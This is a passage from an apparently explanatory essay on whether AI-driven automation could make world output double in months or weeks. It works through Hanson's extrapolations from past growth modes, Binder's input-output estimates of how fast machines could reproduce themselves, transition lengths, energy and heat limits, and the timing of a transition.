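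Governments could restrict the largest training runs, ban AI from jobs such as judging or nursing, or use copyright law to deny developers data. Controls on training are easiest to enforce at first, while training needs huge data centres. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition has halved every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, a training run that needs a conspicuous data centre today would need a thousandth as much computing in 8 to 13 years.

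They expect control of AI to be real but incomplete, like nuclear arms control, because the economic and military rewards for evading it are so large. Their historical example is Britain, which tried to keep its industrial machines and skilled workers from leaving the country between the 1780s and the 1840s. Smugglers got both out, and Parliament eventually gave up.

Restrictions can affect a jump even if they don't last for generations. If countries open one occupation after another to AI over forty years, growth rises gradually, whereas the rise comes later and is steeper if they hold AI back and then all lift their restrictions at the same time.

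Employers might also keep people in charge because AI makes things up or pursues the wrong goal. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which a quarter of tasks stay with people and σ is a third, so output can rise up to eightfold. When discussing unreliable AI, they say this limit could plausibly prevent explosive growth, but when discussing consumer tastes, they say the same limit is high enough to allow it. Both can be true, because an eightfold rise means average growth of 30% a year if it takes eight years and 11% if it takes twenty.

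### Slow adoption by firms

Nordhaus reports a reader's objection that businesses took years or decades to learn how to use steam and electricity. AI could be delayed in the same way because firms have to change how they work, settle who is liable for mistakes and get customers to trust the results.

This objection could rule out a jump without ruling out explosive growth. Suppose full automation eventually multiplies output by 10,000. If that took 80 years, growth would average about 12% a year, which isn't explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is about the longest plausible gap between AI's first large economic effects and full automation, which would mean average growth of 26% to 36% a year. But even 30 years is too long to count as a growth jump.

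AI that could do any job could also install itself, and new firms with no old habits could undercut slow ones. These arguments are stronger for software and office work than for industries where the customer is a government or the equipment lasts for forty years.

### Running out of demand

People may want humans to perform some services no matter how good machines get. Computers have played better chess than any person for decades, but audiences still pay to watch people play. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that 5% to 10% of present economic activity would be worthless to buyers if machines did it. With σ at about 0.7, output could still rise by a factor of several thousand or more. This preference for human work could block explosive growth only if it covered far more of the economy than they guess and people would accept almost no substitutes.

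Nordhaus compared 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012 and found that those whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share of spending. This shift slowed total consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. People also didn't run out of things to want, though Keynes had expected in 1930 that they might within a century.

### Forecasts of small effects

Some economists expect far less from AI than any of the numbers above. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed his inputs that year and estimated 0.7 points, as Jones and Tonetti report. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) project the gains for 65 American industries and get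 up to 0.9 points. They find that Baumol's effect reduces this estimate only slightly if consumers substitute readily between industries or if workers and capital can move freely.

Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the savings on that work. He assumed that within a decade firms would profitably use AI for about 5% of work and save about 15% of the cost of that work, for a total saving of less than 1%. He based the 15% figure on early experiments with language models, before agents could write whole files of code.

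Acemoglu's estimate assumes that advanced AI won't arrive within the decade, so it provides no evidence about what would happen if such AI did arrive. He and the people who forecast explosive growth could agree on every economic parameter and still produce growth estimates that differ a hundredfold, because they expect AI with different capabilities.

### Obstacles that would stop a jump and obstacles that would slow it

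Growth is most likely to avoid both a jump and a gradual explosion if robots continue to work poorly or stay expensive. Suppose AI takes over all cognitive work, which is a third of the economy, and nothing else. With σ at 0.3, output rises by a factor of about 1.8, even if everyone displaced finds equally useful work. Spread over twenty years, that rise would add roughly three percentage points to annual growth, doubling today's rate before it fell back. This would be the biggest boom in the history of the world economy, but it would not be a growth jump or explosive growth.

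If people kept only 10% of tasks, the same assumptions would allow a 27-fold rise, enough for more than twelve years of growth at 30% a year. Laws that reserve a few professions for people, or a preference for human teachers and musicians, would therefore limit how long explosive growth lasted but not prevent it.

Construction times, slow adoption and long experiments are more likely to turn a jump into a gradual rise. The rise would be most gradual if these bottlenecks eased at different times in different industries and countries. Cheap general-purpose robots could ease several of them at once, since the same machines could build factories, staff them and make more robots. A sudden rise is therefore more likely if a single robot design can soon do most physical jobs than if robots get better at one trade at a time.

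## How large the speed-up could be

People have estimated the next growth rate in two ways, and the answers differ by a factor of ten or more. If past growth jumps are a guide, the economy could double every few weeks or months. Calculations of how fast automated factories could build more automated factories give a doubling time of about a year with present-day methods, and several months with better-adapted ones.

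### Doubling times projected from past jumps

Hanson calculates how many times faster each growth mode was than the one before, and assumes the next speed-up will be of similar size. In the three-mode fit, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming (246 times faster), and every 6.3 years under industry (another 144 times faster).

Only those two factors come from economies. Hanson derived a third by treating the evolution of animal brains as the growth mode before hunting. Fossils suggest that the largest animal's mass doubled about every 70 million years and that brain size relative to the body doubled about every 50 million. Together, these imply that the largest brains doubled every 34 million years, so the hunting economy grew about 152 times faster. Hanson acknowledges that brain growth is not directly comparable with economic growth.

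Dividing the current mode's doubling time of 6.3 years (329 weeks) by each factor gives a possible doubling time for the next mode. The fit that sums four exponentials uses 15 years instead of 6.3.

| Past change | Factor, three modes joined | Next doubling time | Factor, four terms added | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brains to hunting | 152 | 2.2 weeks | 148 | 0.1 years |
| Hunting to farming | 246 | 1.3 weeks | 267 | 0.06 years |
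| Farming to industry | 144 | 2.3 weeks | – | – |
| Farming to the unnamed mode | – | – | 15 | 1 year |
| Unnamed mode to industry | – | – | 3.9 | 3.9 years |

Hanson's published figures are 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks for the first fit and 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years for the second. The small differences come from rounding.

He preferred the three-mode fit and called its estimate "remarkably precise", but that precision depends on the formula. Both fits use the same data and match it about equally well, yet the longest doubling time is 2.3 weeks in the three-mode fit and four years in the four-term fit, about 90 times as long. The four-term fit allows slower growth because its unnamed mode splits the change from farming to industry into two smaller steps. If they count as one step, the speed-up factor is 57 and the next doubling time is about three months.

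Hanson first announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), which gave a doubling time between one month and four years, close to the four-term range. The abstract of his later revision gives a doubling time of days. His estimates have varied widely, although the history they are based on has hardly changed.

### Why the starting rate matters so much

In his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson wrote that a 60- to 250-fold speed-up would take the world economy from doubling in about 15 years to doubling in "somewhere from a week to a month". Those times are too short, because dividing 15 years (783 weeks) by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives about three months.

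A starting point of 6.3 years gives 1.3 to 5.5 weeks, which fits the published range. But a factor of 60 is inconsistent with that starting point, because it comes from dividing farming's 900-year doubling time by 15 years. Dividing by 6.3 gives about 144. Four years earlier, Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* had put the factors at 150 to 300, roughly what the 6.3-year figure implies.

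The industrial doubling time affects the projection twice. If it is T years, the last speed-up factor was 900/T, and another speed-up of the same size gives

next doubling time = T ÷ (900/T) = T²/900

| Industrial doubling time | Last speed-up factor | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years | 143 | 2.3 weeks |
| 15 years | 60 | 3 months |
| 23 years, or 3% growth | 39 | 7 months |

A lower estimate of present growth makes the last jump smaller and means the next one starts from a slower rate. The 6.3-year doubling time is the hardest to defend, since the world economy has never grown that fast. If the economy now doubles every 15 to 23 years, a speed-up as large as the industrial one would cut the doubling time to three to seven months. A speed-up as large as the farming one, about 250-fold, would cut it to three to five weeks. In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expects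 doubling "every month or faster", near the fast end of this range.

Speed-ups may also shrink from one jump to the next. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* objects that if every jump is about equally large, growth modes get ever shorter, until output reaches infinity at a finite date. It proposes that each speed-up factor is a quarter of the last, so factors of 250 and 60 would be followed by one of 15. The economy would then double about once a year, growing by 70% to 100% annually. As support, it notes that computing already doubles at about that pace, just as the number of scientific papers doubled every 15 years long before industrial output did.

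That is a reasonable guess, but almost any rule can fit two past factors. The three-mode fit has factors of 246 and 144. If the next factor fell in the same proportion, it would be 84, and the doubling time would be about four weeks instead of a year.

Hanson replies to people who find such numbers absurd that a forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as absurd beforehand. He is right that strangeness alone is a poor reason to reject a forecast, but skeptics can still fairly ask what kind of economy could physically double in a month.

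### How fast machines could copy themselves

Output cannot for long double faster than the machines, buildings, power stations and robots that produce it can build a second set of themselves. Suppose that would take them a year if they built nothing else. Output could still double in six months if every plant had been running half the week and switched to running all of it, but that could not be repeated. Better technology could raise output further, but it would also help machines make more machines, so the time they need to reproduce themselves would fall too. The limit applies least to software, which people can copy without building anything, but software is a small part of output.

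Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates the self-reproduction time in a series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses data on what each of 398 American industries buys from the others, how much equipment it holds and how fast that equipment wears out. Wassily Leontief developed this method, called input-output analysis, in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points.

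Binder replaces all workers with computing hardware and $30,000 robots, but otherwise keeps technology as it was in 2017. He then calculates the fastest this economy could grow, adding one obstacle at a time. The table shows the doubling times.

| Obstacles included so far | Plants staffed day and night, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|
| None; labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
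| Robots and computers cost something to build | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy get more expensive | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

The last row means growth of about 38% and 77% a year, so it counts as explosive growth even after allowing for consumption. The result doesn't depend much on the price of robots. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the 11 months in the second row would become 18.

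These rates are much higher than the 3% a year in the earlier calculation, which assumed a fully automated economy with today's saving rate and output per unit of capital. Reinvesting everything would raise that to 28%. Most of the remaining difference comes from what the economy produces. Much of today's capital consists of houses, shops and offices, which do not make machines. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output and construction 20%, compared with 1% and 5% in the United States today.

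So his doubling time of about a year describes an economy that has already reorganised itself for growth. In a separate simulation of the build-up in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) finds that electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in two. He also measures physical output without converting it into GWP, which could grow more slowly than the number of machines if machines became very cheap relative to everything else.

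Binder says his result is in line with other estimates that assume full automation, including 2025 work by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar and by Epoch AI. Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, divides the "industrial explosion" into three phases. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, describes these as AI directing human workers, then machines that reproduce without human labour, then manufacturing with atomic precision. It also covers the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources would set.

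Epoch AI's simulation model GATE, also from 2025, includes the years before full automation. It links spending on computing hardware to the share of tasks AI can do, and links that share to output and further investment. Its growth rates therefore depend on both when automation happens and how fast the number of machines can grow.

Hanson's economic model of machine intelligence also pointed to a doubling time of about a year, though he thought it could be much shorter. His projection from history is at least several times faster, so it assumes some improvement in production beyond replacing workers.

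### Would anyone build that many machines?

Binder's figures are maximums, and an economy could fall well short of them if people wanted other things. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Other readers answered that governments in an arms race, or movements trying to remake the world, could want almost unlimited production. The first reader replied that these were very particular scenarios rather than a normal extension of today's economy.

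Binder argues that competition would force high investment. If two countries of equal size could each grow at a continuous rate of 80% a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the other's output after two years. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would still double every 20 months, so fast growth does not require people to give up consumption.

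The competitive argument is strong for rivals that fear each other but weaker for a world at peace, where people might prefer more care, space and entertainment to more steelworks. A forum post introducing an interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026) makes a similar point, that these analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

Another reader thought the most advanced computer chips might be the main bottleneck, because extra money may not quickly expand such a complicated industry. Binder replied that chips, even if expensive, are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that firms can make up for long delivery times by expanding production earlier. He conceded he had not studied the question in detail. His cost calculations don't settle the question, because an industry can be a small part of the economy and still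 be hard to double in a year.

### From a year to a month

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's central estimate is that the economy could double every four to eight months if producers redesigned their methods for cheap robot labour, without inventing anything new. Factories would no longer need offices, payroll departments or vehicles with drivers' cabs. They would also buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billion-fold during the life of a thirty-year machine, so the extra durability would be worth very little.

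Old production methods would become useful again. A 1947 steel mill used many workers and relatively little machinery for each ton of steel, which is an advantage when workers are cheap and machines are scarce. Binder calculates that the maximum growth rate American production methods could support has more than halved since 1947. He calls this part of the work a "grab bag" of effects, and for some of them he extrapolates from evidence about small wage changes to a collapse in the cost of labour.

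At such speeds, delays matter more than how productive the machines are. In a simple version of Binder's model, growth satisfies

g = A·e^(−gL)

where A is how much new capital a unit of capital produces in a year, L is the delay in years before new capital starts working, and g is the continuous growth rate. With a six-month delay, the economy doubles in about 12 months if A is 1, in three months if A is 10, and in six weeks if A is 100. Making the machines a hundred times as productive shortens the doubling time only eightfold.

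For an economy to double every month, its productive stock would have to produce its own value every 44 days, assuming new machines start working without delay. Each month of delay halves that time, because the economy doubles again before the new machines start working. A one-month delay leaves 22 days, and a three-month delay leaves five and a half. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which Binder takes as about the best present practice. The average delay for materials used in such a project is roughly three months, because builders install some of them near the end. Monthly doubling therefore requires much faster construction as well as much more productive machines.

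Energy is less of an obstacle than it first appears. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mostly because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder describes a minimal alternative, designed with help from the AI model Claude, in which a thin plastic film is rolled out over the ground, stapled down, and lasts one year. The whole system, including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days.

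He calculates that the system can double every 16 days, counting the factories that make it and the time needed to build them. The doubling time ranges from ten days to a month across several designs and a range of shipping delays. But some of the technology is unproven. Nobody yet mass-produces the solar cells the system uses, and tests of one battery catalyst have lasted only hundreds of hours, though the catalyst would have to work for a year.

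Even if the design works, it gives a limit for only one industry. Robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could be slower to expand. A commenter on the series suggests making the machinery smaller, since many industrial processes run five times as fast at a fifth of the size. He estimates that a miniature machine shop could copy itself in about five weeks, though he notes that ovens and electric motors don't speed up this way.

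The fastest algae double every couple of hours, so very fast self-reproduction is physically possible. But an economy also has to generate electricity and build rigid structures, which algae do not do.

The slower historical projections give doubling times of three to seven months, which largely overlap with Binder's four to eight months for redesigned production. Doubling in three to eight months would be roughly 35 to 95 times faster than today's 23 years. The agreement is partly luck, since the historical projections come from a single past jump, from farming to industry, and Binder's estimate comes from American industrial statistics. Still, it makes a doubling time of several months more credible than one of two weeks, and doubling every month or faster depends on machinery that nobody has built.

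### Five growth rates compared

The investment figures for 10% and 30% in the table below use the earlier formula for a fully automated economy, with 5% of capital wearing out each year.

| Growth | Who defends it | What it requires physically | Has anything comparable happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% a year; doubles in 20 years | Economists who expect AI to have modest effects, including many who answer surveys | About the present rate of investment and technical progress | Yes, in the world economy today |
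| 10%; 7.3 years | Jones and Tonetti, in their faster simulation for around 2040 | Investing 45% of output, with today's output per unit of capital | China, for three decades while it was catching up |
| 30%; 2.6 years | Erdil and Besiroglu, at roughly even odds if AI can do most human work | Investing half of output, with about twice today's output per unit of capital | Guyana, in some recent years as it opened new oil fields; no large economy |
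| 100%; 1 year | Binder, as a maximum with nearly full reinvestment; Foresight Institute | Full automation, an economy made up largely of heavy industry, and factories built within months | No economy; computer hardware has doubled every one to two years |
| About 409,500%; 1 month | Hanson | A productive stock that makes its own value in 22 days and waits only a month for new capital to start working | No economy; algae double much faster |

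## How long the transition and the fast growth could last

A forecast that output will one day double every month doesn't specify how long the transition to that pace will take or how long the fast growth mode will last once it begins. Forecasters often conflate the two, but a ten-year transition could lead to a growth mode that lasts only one year.

### Past transitions

Hanson observes that each transition took less than one doubling time of the old growth mode, but the share varied widely. In his three-mode fit, the shift to farming took about 2,400 years, or 1% of the old doubling time, and the shift to industry took about 430 years, or 47%. The same shares of today's 23-year doubling time would be three months and eleven years. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, his book about an economy run by copied human minds, Hanson suggests a transition of ten years or less.

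The farming share is the less reliable of the two. In an essay for a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, Ege Erdil puts the transitions at roughly 1,000 and 200 years. He adds that nobody agrees on output in the hunting era, and that the era may have begun around 200,000 BCE rather than two million BCE, with a doubling time closer to 10,000 years. A 2,400-year transition would then have taken about a quarter of the old doubling time, equivalent to five or six years today.

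### From slightly faster growth to annual doubling

Hanson simulated a new transition, after which output doubles every 2.3 weeks. In his formula, it is as gradual as the shift to industry. He chose 2041 as the starting year for illustration. That year, the growth rate rises by 6%, for example from 3% to 3.2%. By 2047, output has multiplied by more than it did between two million BCE and 2040.

His 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum describes a similar path. Within three years of noticeably departing from normal growth, the economy doubles every year, and within two more years it might grow a million-fold.

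These results depend largely on *a*, the sharpness parameter in the formula that joins an old mode to a new one. It controls how much a new mode affects total growth while it is still small. When the new mode is a thousandth the size of the old one, it already has 34% of the weight in the overall growth rate if *a* is 0.094, the value for industry, but only about one part in 16 million if *a* is 2.4, the value for farming. With the farming value, the overall growth rate hardly changes until the new mode is nearly as large as the old one.

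With the industrial value and a new doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the extra growth increases about 4.4-fold each year at first. If growth starts one percentage point above today's 3%, the economy's doubling time falls each year, from 17 years to 9 years, then 3 years, 10 months, 12 weeks and about a month. This agrees with Hanson's figure of three years to annual doubling. The million-fold rise would then take nearly three more years instead of two. If the new doubling time were 1.3 weeks, two years would be more than enough.

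The transition also takes longer if the new growth mode is slower. The table uses Hanson's formula to show the transition's length for several new doubling times, counting from when growth is one percentage point above normal to when the new mode has 90% of the weight.

| New doubling time | Transition as gradual as industry's | Transition as sharp as farming's |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 weeks | 6.5 years | 3 months |
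| 1 month | 11 years | 5 months |
| 3 months | 30 years | 14 months |
| 6 months | 56 years | 2.2 years |
| 1 year | 102 years | 4 years |

So in this formula, less extreme forecasts also imply a less sudden transition. In the comparison of estimates, doubling times of several months seemed most credible. The economy would take more than 23 years to reach that pace if the transition were as gradual as the one to industry, which is too slow for a growth jump. If the transition were as sharp as the one to farming, it would take a year or two.

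The column that applies to AI depends partly on whether AI replaces the old economy or works alongside it. Machines that can do all human work would compete with workers much as farmers competed with hunters. Machines that still need people for many tasks would be more like early industry, which worked alongside farming.

The industrial value may also be too low, because countries industrialised at different times and the world total combines their separate transitions. Software can spread between countries in seconds, but building power stations and getting building permits takes much longer. The two past values of *a* differ 25-fold, so the length of the next transition is very uncertain under the formula, even if its speed-up is known.

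### How much warning there would be

Erdil estimates that past transitions became visible less than half a doubling time before they happened. Output now doubles about every 20 years, so a transition might show no sign until less than a decade before it. He concludes that today's ordinary growth figures shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the odds of a transition over the next century.

The British record fits his rule reasonably well. Growth in Britain had already picked up three centuries before the steam-powered factory, and three centuries is about a third of the time the economy took to double in the farming era. The equivalent today would be eight years. But no one kept national accounts in 1500, and economists discovered the change only much later.

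Modern statistics are far better, but they would not help much in the first stage of Hanson's path, because world growth of 3.2% instead of 3% would be indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuations. Growth would take about another year to reach one percentage point above normal, and even then a skeptic could reasonably attribute it to a good year. Annual doubling would follow about three years later, so anyone who waited for two or three years of clearly abnormal growth would have very little time left before it.

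Earlier signs of the transition might appear in small parts of the economy. Hanson suggests looking for activities that already grow at the pace of the next growth mode, as scientific journals once did. Erdil thinks AI research is now the only serious candidate. But such a search would produce many false alarms because, as Hanson warns, many activities grow much faster than the economy and nearly always slow down once the economy's size limits them.

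Even a true alarm may give little notice if the new activity grows fast enough. An industry that makes up 0.1% of world output and doubles every year adds only a tenth of a percentage point to growth. A little over three years later it adds one point, and three years after that, eight or nine. If it doubled every month instead, each of these steps would take about three months.

How much notice people get also depends on which part of the new technology arrives last. Emulating a brain requires cheap computers, detailed brain scans and good models of brain cells, and Hanson (2016) considers each possibility in *The Age of Em*. If computers are last, people can see the change coming and many take part. If scans are last, people still see it coming, but fewer take part. If cell models are last, the transition is narrow and comes as a surprise.

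Similar reasoning applies to other kinds of AI. If the remaining obstacle is the price of robots or computing, firms can follow that price and plan for when machines become cheaper than workers. If the obstacle is a missing idea, firms have no price to follow, and the hardware to use the idea widely may already exist when someone finds it.

Davidson's models give more reason to expect a visible build-up. His 2021 report for Open Philanthropy separates the arrival of human-level AI from the later time when growth has had a chance to "ramp up" to 30%. In 2023, he modelled how more computing power and better algorithms lead to automation. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to being able to do all of it.

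Three years is short, but AI able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work would itself be a clear warning, and it would probably follow years of visible progress. Davidson's three-year estimate also covers only what AI is able to do. Adoption and construction take more time, so output would accelerate later. In the slower simulations of bottlenecks described earlier, the build-up takes decades.

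These arguments are consistent with Erdil's rule, which is about signs of a coming transition in the historical record. People who follow AI, wages, factory orders and electricity use may have several years' notice of a change that shows up in GWP only a year or two before GWP starts doubling every year.

### How many doublings a fast growth mode might last

Past growth modes varied enormously in length but much less in how many times output doubled. IEEE Spectrum gives nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, compared with 16 for the growth of animal brains. Erdil similarly suggests about ten, within a factor of two. Hanson says he doesn't know why the numbers should be similar.

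One possible reason is that, as Hanson suggests, a new mode becomes feasible only when the economy reaches a certain size. If so, a mode would end once output had grown enough to make the next one possible, and a faster-growing mode would end sooner. But the size thresholds need not be evenly spaced. In Hanson's four-term fit, the unnamed mode between farming and industry lasted only about three doublings.

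With a doubling time of one month, 8 to 16 doublings would take 8 to 16 months. At 2.3 weeks, they would take 4 to 8.5 months, and at six months, 4 to 8 years. Output would end up between 256 and about 65,000 times its starting level.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the next era to last a year or two. Its typical inhabitant would be an emulated mind running about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so one calendar month would feel like 83 years. *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, argues that ten monthly doublings would leave time for at least ten subjective centuries of cultural and technical change. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says that "something else" would follow the era, but he doesn't know what.

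But factories, mines and power lines would not run a thousand times as fast, and people outside the computers would still experience the era as a single year. The idea also depends on emulations, because other AI systems might work quickly without having lives or careers in which a century could seem to pass.

Treating the transition and the fast mode as two separate periods is also a problem because, if the transition is gradual, much of the growth happens before the economy reaches the new rate. On the path to a 2.3-week doubling time, output has doubled eight extra times by about 4.7 years after growth first rises one percentage point above normal. At that point the new mode still has only 41% of the weight. The next eight doublings take eight months. If the economy can manage only 16 such doublings, it reaches that limit when output is doubling every three and a half weeks, and it never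 reaches the projected rate.

Hanson's industrial mode has the same odd feature. By 2000 it had already produced more than nine doublings, although in his fit it would not overtake the old mode until 2020. So a forecast of a very short doubling time also needs to include an estimate of how much growth will happen before output reaches that pace.

### Physical limits

Energy would become a limit after roughly the same number of doublings. About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the earth, and people use about 20 terawatts. If output required as much energy per dollar as it does today, it could double about 13 times before the economy needed all that sunlight. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the supply is a thousand times present use, which would allow ten doublings. If output doubled every month, the economy would reach these two limits about three months apart.

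Fusion or some other energy source would not remove the problem, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* calculates that a little over 400 years of 2% annual growth in energy use, or about twelve doublings, would make the earth's surface hot enough to boil water.

Better efficiency could postpone these limits. If energy use grew at half the percentage rate of output, 13 doublings of energy would support 26 doublings of output. Computing power could double many more times. Vinding's *The future of growth* quotes a calculation that the best possible one-kilogram computer would outperform present ones by about forty orders of magnitude, or 133 doublings. At the pace of Moore's law, the historical trend in chip capacity, computers would reach that limit in 250 years.

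Moving industry into space would also help, but it could not sustain growth for long by historical standards. In *This Can't Go On* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that the galaxy doesn't contain enough atoms for today's growth rate to last another 10,000 years. At 2% a year, output would multiply by about 3 × 10^70 in 8,200 years. A version of Vinding's essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk puts the number of atoms in the galaxy at about 10^70, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

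Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, addresses the objection that creativity can keep making life better without using more material. The objection is fair for the next few doublings of the economy, since a good song needs no more atoms than a bad one. It is much harder to believe for 8,200 years of growth, because people would have to value what each atom provides more than everything the world now produces.

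Each limit allows a certain number of doublings, so the time it takes to reach depends on the growth rate:

| Limit | Doublings | At 3% a year | At 30% a year | Doubling every six months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of past growth modes | 8–16 | 190–375 years | 21–42 years | 4–8 years | 8–16 months |
| All sunlight reaching the earth, at today's efficiency | 13 | 305 years | 34 years | 6.5 years | 13 months |
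| One present-day world economy per atom in the solar system | 189 | 4,400 years | 500 years | 95 years | 16 years |
| One per atom in the galaxy | 233 | 5,500 years | 610 years | 116 years | 19 years |

The times in the last row are impossible at the faster rates, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and nobody could reach most of it within a century. Travel time would stop fast growth long before atoms ran out. Hanson similarly concludes that fast growth modes would be short. Even a mode that took two years to double would last only forty years if it ran for twenty doublings, and he thinks fundamental limits would follow within a few decades at most.

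### What could follow

Fast growth would end most gradually if it slowed as the economy approached a maximum level of output. In the standard model of such a slowdown, the logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the gap between current and maximum output, measured as a share of the maximum. Even then, an economy that had been doubling monthly would go from a tenth of its maximum output to nine-tenths in about six months. The end of fast growth would feel almost as abrupt as its beginning, though output would stay high.

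Growth might also settle at a slower but still positive rate, as new discoveries or expansion into space gradually raised the limit on output. A year of monthly doubling would make the economy about 4,000 times as large as today's. Growth of 3% a year would then look like stagnation by comparison, though it would add about 120 times today's world output every year.

A still faster mode could follow instead. Another 60-fold speed-up would cut a one-month doubling time to about twelve hours. In Overcoming Bias' *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson observes that new ways of calculating and communicating appeared around the middle of each past era and seem to have made the next era possible. Reasoning and language came before farming, and mathematics and writing came before industry. The present era has produced computers and digital communication. He guesses that emulated minds might invent a language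 for sharing brain states. He calls the inference weak because it rests on three cases. A new form of communication also would not loosen the limits on energy and heat.

The last possibility is collapse. Roodman argues that output could implode if economic growth undermines something it depends on, such as natural resources. In his multi-factor model, an explosion or implosion eventually affects every input at once. He takes this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

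Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, is more pessimistic and compares industrial growth to a cancer that ends when its burden becomes lethal. He estimates that growth will reach thermodynamic limits in less than 400 years, or about 26 years after artificial superintelligence is invented. These estimates roughly match the time ten doublings would take, which is 380 years at his figure for growth since industrialization (38 years per doubling) and 26 years at 30% annual growth (2.6 years per doubling).

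The arithmetic supports a limit on growth within that time, but it doesn't show that civilization must collapse when it reaches the limit. Firms that ran short of energy or cooling would face rising prices and could stop expanding. Collapse is more likely if the damage appears only after a delay. If a harmful effect takes two years to become visible, an economy growing by 3% a year will have grown by 6% in that time, while one that doubles every month will be 17 million times larger.

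## When it could happen

Forecasters who extrapolate from past growth modes have dated the next jump anywhere from 1963 to 2162. Forecasts based on AI mostly point to the middle of this century or earlier, but they are forecasts of when the technology will arrive, and output would respond only some time later.

### Ten dates from one record

Hanson assumed that the economy would double about as many times in the industrial mode as it had in an earlier one. He combined two fits, several earlier modes and two ways of counting doublings to get ten "sample dates" for the next transition.

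| What the industrial mode shares with an earlier mode | Unnamed mode | Farming | Hunting | Animal brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of world output, four terms added | 1963 | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |
| Doublings of world output, three modes joined | – | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| Doublings of the mode itself while it is the largest, three modes joined | – | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the ten dates had already passed without a jump when Hanson published them in 2000, so the first test will come in 2032.

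The dates in the last row are counted from 2020, when industry overtakes the old economy in the three-mode fit, and assume that industry doubles every 6.3 years. At 20 years per doubling, which is close to the actual pace, the same numbers of doublings give 2171, 2198 and 2340. The first row's dates, 2032 and 2066, are hard to reproduce from Hanson's table. In that table, industry had contributed 6.3 doublings by 2000, compared with 7.5 for farming and 8.7 for hunting. Adding the doublings industry still needed to match them, at 15 years each, gives 2018 and 2036.

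Hanson trusted dates less than growth rates, because his three-mode fit to data up to 1900 put industry's takeover 40 years later than his fit to the full data did. A growth rate can be estimated from how steeply output climbs, but the takeover date also depends on how big the new mode already is, which is hard to judge while the old one is much larger. If a mode doubles every 6.3 years, an 80-fold error in its size moves the date by 40 years. Industry had already been growing for a century by 1900, whereas nobody has yet measured the next mode, so its date can only be estimated by analogy.

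### Years, doublings or total output

The answer depends far more on the choice of clock than on the choice of fit. There have been two transitions in about two million years. If the chance is the same every year, the chance of another in the 74 years to 2100 is

74 × 2 / 2,000,000 = 0.007%

There have also been two transitions in about 27 doublings of output: 8.9 under hunting, 7.6 under farming and a little over ten under industry. At 3% growth, output will double about three more times by 2100. If the chance is the same in every doubling, the chance of another transition by then is

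1 − (25/27)³ = 21%

So the same two events give odds that differ by a factor of almost 3,000. A third way of measuring time, by total economic output, widens the range further. Hanson suggests that the number of chances to discover a new growth mode might be proportional to the size of the economy. By rough estimates, everything people have ever produced equals about 40 years of output at today's level, and at 3% growth the world will produce about another 265 years' worth by 2100.

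| Clock | Two transitions in | Still to come by 2100 | Chance of another transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2,000,000 years | 74 years | 0.007% |
| Doublings of output | 27 doublings | About 3 | About 20% |
| Total output | About 40 years' worth at today's level | About 265 years' worth | Over 99% |

The historical record is strong evidence against assuming that a transition is equally likely in any year. If transitions came at random moments in two million years, the chance that both would fall in the last 7,000 is about one in 80,000. The yearly chance also depends on when the hunting era began. If it began only 200,000 years ago, the yearly chance rises tenfold, but the number of times the economy doubled stays the same because it depends only on the economy's size at the beginning and the end.

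Total output also fits poorly, but in the opposite direction, and the evidence against it is weaker. Both transitions had begun by 1820, when people had produced only about a quarter of all output to date. If each transition were equally likely to begin at any point in total output, both would begin that early about one time in sixteen.

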